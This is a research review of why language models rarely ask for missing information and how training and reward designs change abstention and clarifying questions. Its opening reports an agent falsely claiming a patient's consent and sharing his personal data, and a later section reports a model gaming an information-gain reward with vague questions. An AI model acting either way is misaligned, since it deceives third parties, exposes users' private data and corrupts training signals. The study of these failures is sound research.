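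Agents can also keep working for too long. In *BABA-Bench*, a model called Inkling used all 150 actions in 54 percent of its runs and reached the required outcomes in under 8 percent. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's limit from 50 to 200 turns steadily improved its results, but further turns added very little. Once success is unlikely enough, more work only costs money, and an honest account of what remains is more useful to the user.

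Carrying on can also do damage. In one *BABA-Bench* case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. Claude Opus 5 then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and falsely said that he had consented. All sixteen runs that reached every required outcome in this case also put a false authorisation on a consent form. The agent could have asked the patient for permission. Stopping to report that it lacked permission would also have served him better, although it would have counted as a failure on outcomes.

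## Why do reasoning models still rarely ask for missing information?

Some questions can't be answered until the user supplies another fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A model can reason for 20,000 tokens without finding out the weight. It should ask, or at least explain that the dose depends on the weight.

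Most studies of this problem measure abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because information is missing or no answer exists. They usually count clarifying questions as abstention, along with "I don't know" and answers that point out what is unclear, so abstention rates don't show how often a model asks for missing information.

### What a guess earns and what a question earns

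Suppose a user asks for last year's sales, which could equally well mean the calendar year or the financial year. The automatic check accepts the figure for only one of them. A model that picks one and calculates correctly will be right half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. If the model asks which year the user means, nobody replies, the episode ends without an answer, and the reward is 0.

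More reasoning can't raise the 0.5, because both figures are calculated correctly and nothing in the prompt favours either. Retrying helps with a multiplication because the model can sometimes tell that its first answer was wrong.

GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, would discourage asking for missing information. Suppose 16 attempts include eight right guesses, which earn a reward of 1, and seven wrong guesses and one question, which earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so a right guess has an advantage of +1, while a wrong guess and the question each have −1. Over many such tasks, training would reinforce guesses about as often as it penalized them, but it would penalize every question. GPT-5's habit of stopping to wait for the user similarly hurt its performance in *NL2Repo-Bench*, where no user was there to reply.

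Now add a simulated user who replies, and charge the model 0.1 for each question. The model asks, learns which year the user means, and earns 0.9. More generally, if the likelier meaning has probability p and a question costs c, asking is better than guessing when

1 − c > p.

With a cost of 0.1, the model should ask unless it is at least 90 percent sure what the user means.

The question also has to be a good one. If the reply settles the meaning with probability q, and the model otherwise guesses, asking earns

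q + (1 − q)/2 − 0.1.

Asking a question that clarifies the task only one time in five earns a reward of 0.5, the same as guessing. So rewarding the final answer can favour asking, but only if training includes unclear tasks and someone to reply, and the model already asks useful questions sometimes.

### Which stage of training lowers abstention?

Paid demonstrations contain few questions, raters judge a question before the user has replied, and RLVR usually has no user at all. Each of these explanations predicts that the finished model will rarely ask, so measuring how often it asks does little to identify the cause. Testing the same model after each stage of training is more informative because it shows where the behaviour changes.

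Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. They tested the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the versions after SFT, after preference tuning, and after RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that software can check. For each version they measured recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

On most kinds of question, recall tended to rise during SFT and preference tuning and then fell during RLVR. The example of the two years would predict that fall. The fall can't have come from new demonstrations, because the model was learning from its own attempts at that stage.

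Recall on questions that lack a key detail, like the one about the dog, instead dropped sharply during SFT, and the later stages didn't make up the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained too few such questions, though they did not test this by adding some. Their suspicion fits the part of the short-data explanation about content. InstructGPT's contractors likewise had little chance to demonstrate asking a useful question, however long they spent.

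Both SFT and RLVR seem to have made this model guess more often, on partly different questions. The drop in abstention during SFT may look larger than it was. A base model sometimes fails to answer because it continues the text in another direction, and the automated judge could have mistaken this for abstention. The judge was right on 88 percent of a sample of responses from two finished chat models, but that figure may not apply to a base model.

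### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 (the version of s1 trained on R1's traces), with the chat models they were built from. The test drew on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24 percent less than the chat models, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science.

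After the chat stage, both models were trained only to imitate long traces, so the longer demonstrations made abstention worse in these models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail to ask because their demonstrations were short. Nearly all of the traces end in an answer, so the models probably learned to keep going until they reached one.

When s1.1's reasoning budget rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more questions correctly, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. Both chat models and reasoning models abstained more often when given a system prompt that described when not to answer.

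The models often seemed to notice that information was missing. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning traces as well as the final answers, yet the final answers were still definite. In some cases the model made up the missing information.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a wider set of models. It compares reasoning and chat versions from six model families on answerable and unanswerable questions. The prompt warned every model that information might be missing and told it to abstain and stop reasoning in that case. Even so, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. The chat models were better at abstaining, a result that came mainly from four of the six pairs.

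An automated judge then marked where each trace first mentioned the missing information. The first mention came within roughly the first quarter of the trace, and much of what followed was probably unnecessary. Some models then assumed a typical value for the missing information, such as the number of students on a campus, and calculated an answer from it.

For comparison, Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 people online and analysed the results of the 83 who passed an attention check. They recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less well than answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both. The reasoning models' traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and the posterior probability that they were longer is 85 percent.

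The task was also easier for people in one respect, because they had seen examples of both types of question and could click a button marked "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to raise the problem in their own text. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the models' difficulty. This is plausible, but developers often change more than one thing between a chat model and its reasoning version, so this comparison isolates the cause less well than the Tülu checkpoints do.

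### Rating a question after the user has replied

Another possible cause is that replies are rated one at a time. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why chat models seldom ask. They tested a remedy, judging a question by what happens after the user replies, but did not trace the habit to the ratings of any existing chat model.

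They used factual questions for which several people had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as the one a particular user wanted. A simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. Suppose two of four users mean American football and two mean soccer. A direct answer can satisfy only two of them, but asking which sport they mean can satisfy all four, so the clarifying question can score higher. If the scores were equal, they preferred the direct answer, which discouraged unnecessary questions.

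Zhang and colleagues first trained models that always asked a question. For all three base models, training on these later judgements produced final answers that better matched what users wanted than training with a reward model built from ratings of single replies. The difference was 4.4 to 5.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The later judgements therefore led to more useful questions, but because both versions always asked, this comparison doesn't show whether single-reply ratings make models ask less.

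They also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Judging by the average number of turns, these models asked in 12 to 43 percent of cases after SFT and in 56 to 61 percent after training on the later judgements. They didn't train a version on single-reply ratings for comparison, so the extra turn may not be the reason for the increase. The Llama 2 version was barely better than chance at identifying questions that people had labelled ambiguous (53.7 percent correct, against 52.1 for random choices).

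The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Each user knew the correct answer, and asking improved results even when the original question was unambiguous and there should have been nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it.

In the Tülu results, abstention rose during preference tuning on most kinds of question, which doesn't support the rating account. The results don't rule it out either, because a careful answer with caveats counts as abstention and may please a rater, while a reply that only asks a question may not.

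### Rewarding a model for declining to guess

If RLVR lowers abstention because every training problem has an answer, then adding problems without one should raise it. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on a set in which about 60 percent of the questions were unanswerable and abstaining on those counted as correct. Their reward, called SURE, was

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

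Here a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that identifies the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after sentence 40 scores 0.625. If it stopped after sentence 12, it would score about 0.92. A model could also raise its score by first mentioning the gap later, but in these runs the first mention stayed in about the same place or came earlier.

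Abstention improved in all four models. The paper reports an average gain of 14.7 percent in its summary and 17.5 percentage points in its results. However, a simpler reward for correctness alone also improved abstention, so the main cause was probably the unanswerable questions in the training set. SURE's extra reward term mostly shortened the reasoning. On unanswerable questions, the average trace fell from 1,261 tokens to 591 under SURE and to 1,170 under the simpler reward. An ordinary length penalty cut it to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nine percentage points, compared with three under SURE.

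Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, went further and rewarded a model for explaining what was missing. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written, and then trained it with GRPO on a mix of about 70 percent answerable and 30 percent unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for the right format, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
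|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the gap correctly named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without the gap correctly named | −1 | 0.3 |

The penalty of −1 determines how sure the model should be before it declines. Suppose it would get 60 percent of answerable questions right and can name the gap in 80 percent of unanswerable ones. Declining then earns an average of 0.86 when a question really has no answer. If u is the probability that it has none, the model does better by declining when

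0.86u − (1 − u) > 0.6(1 − u),

which means when u is above about 65 percent. Without the penalty, the threshold falls to about 41 percent, and the model should decline much more often. Liang and colleagues found just that.

| Version of the model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrongly declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
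| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reward only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Full training, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Before training, the model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its "I don't know" was almost useless for telling whether a question had an answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the version trained without unanswerable questions, which had the highest accuracy but almost never declined to answer.

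Training with the reward alone taught the model to decline about as often as the full training did, but the model could rarely name what was missing. The ability to do so came mostly from the demonstrations, which another model had written. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, one of them unanswerable, also had a large effect. The untrained model then declined 59.2 percent of unanswerable questions, so it could evidently recognise many of them already but didn't do so by default. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the same examples barely changed how often it declined but greatly improved its explanations.

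Abstain-R1 can tell the dog's owner that the weight is missing. But in training the episode ended there, so the model never practiced using a reply. Liang and colleagues also left out ambiguous requests, like the one about last year's sales.

### Rewarding a model for asking

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions and use the replies. In their main test, users ask about financial tables. For example, one user asks for the operating loss carryforward amount, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o played the user and was told which year the user meant. The model could ask up to three questions before it answered.

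The basic reward was the overlap between the model's final answer and the correct one. Li and colleagues added a reward for useful questions,

log P(correct answer | dialogue with the reply) − log P(correct answer | dialogue without it),

where a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the question gains log 3, or about 1.1, which they multiplied by 0.3. They also added a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask. Asking about a clear request cost 0.3 as well.

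| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on clarification dialogues | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| SFT, then reward for the answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| The same, plus reward for useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| The same, plus bonus and penalties only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

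In the first row, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 dialogues that contained clarification, yet it never asked in testing. This is surprising if the lack of questions in demonstrations is to blame. The fine-tuning lasted only 84 steps, so asking may have become more likely while answering at once remained the most likely first move. More dialogues, or a larger share of ambiguous requests, might have worked better, but adding some questions to the demonstrations was clearly not enough here.

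The second row complicates the example of the two years. The model could get answers from a simulated user without penalty, yet it asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. The likely obstacle is that it rarely tried asking. Li and colleagues used five attempts per problem, so if the model asks in 1 percent of its attempts, only about 5 percent of the groups of five contain a question. Partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one may also have made guessing more attractive.

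With the bonus, the model asked far more often, including when it had no need to. Failing to ask about an ambiguous request lowers the reward by 0.6 compared with asking, while an unnecessary question lowers it by 0.3. Ignoring the other rewards, the model should therefore ask whenever it estimates at least a one-in-three chance that the request is ambiguous. Only 16 percent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same share, about six in ten of the requests the fully trained model asked about were already clear. The model asked less often on general knowledge questions from two other datasets, in 5.6 and 9.4 percent of cases.

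The bonus requires someone to label each training request as ambiguous or clear. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, the last four rows share one base model and one set of demonstrations, so the rise from 8.7 to 87.3 percent came from the reward design.

### Vague questions and a helpful user

Rewarding a model for gaining information can teach it to ask bad questions if the simulated user is too helpful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, where they trained a small model to ask customers questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The small model read the agent's conversation and tool results, then decided whether to ask one.

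Each question's reward was the increase in the average log-probability of the customer's true goal after the question and reply. For example, one customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay any difference with a particular gift card. Asking about the payment method revealed the card number and earned a reward of 0.65, while asking the customer to confirm the exchange added no new information and earned −0.05.

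In preliminary runs, however, the model learned to ask over and over whether the customer had anything to add. The simulated customer had instructions to reveal information gradually and answered each vague question with another detail. The model could therefore earn high rewards without learning to work out what was missing. Deng and colleagues then rewrote the customer's instructions so that vague questions got replies such as "No, that's all." They give no figures for the early runs, so it's unclear how common this behavior was.

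After training with the stricter customer, the small model asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2. The agent succeeded in 17.8 percent of tasks with the trained model's help, 14.9 percent with the untrained model's help, and 15.4 percent with neither. Across five agents, the average success rate was 27.3 percent with the trained model and 23.6 percent with no model asking questions. The tests covered only 165 tasks, so some of these gains may be noise.

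In a control in the same study, the original agent succeeded in only 18 percent of tasks even when the simulated customer gave all the details in the first message. Most of its failures therefore had a cause other than missing information, which limits how much it could gain from asking better questions.

The untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task, and larger models in the same role, up to DeepSeek-V3.1, asked between 2.7 and 5.1. These models ask readily when their only job is to decide whether to ask. Similarly, when Li and colleagues used a prompt that let an untrained model choose between asking and answering, it asked a question in response to about 41 percent of clear requests and 33 percent of ambiguous ones. Getting a model to ask more is easier than getting it to ask when the reply will matter.

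### Asking before a long run

Asking a question is more useful when a wrong guess would waste more work. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that browse the web for perhaps half an hour and then write a report. If a product manager interested only in commercial products asks for a report about deep research agents, an agent that guesses wrong could spend the whole half hour on academic methods.

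Developers of commercial research agents already deal with this by building in a step where the agent asks the user questions before the research starts, so the model doesn't have to decide to ask during the work. Luo and colleagues report that these steps often reveal too little of what the user wants.

They trained their own agent in two stages. In the first, the agent read fixed dialogues up to a certain point and earned a reward if its next question was close in meaning to something the user had not yet explained. A turn also earned a full point for format if it asked one question, half a point if it asked two, and nothing if it asked more. After this stage, the agent still repeated itself, asked irrelevant questions and failed to adapt to what the user told it.

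In the second stage, Luo and colleagues had the agent talk to a simulated user who answered the agent's own questions, and they penalised repeated and irrelevant questions. The agent had seen good questions and replies in the fixed dialogues, but it could not learn from them what to do after asking a bad question itself. Models that imitate another model's corrections have the same difficulty.
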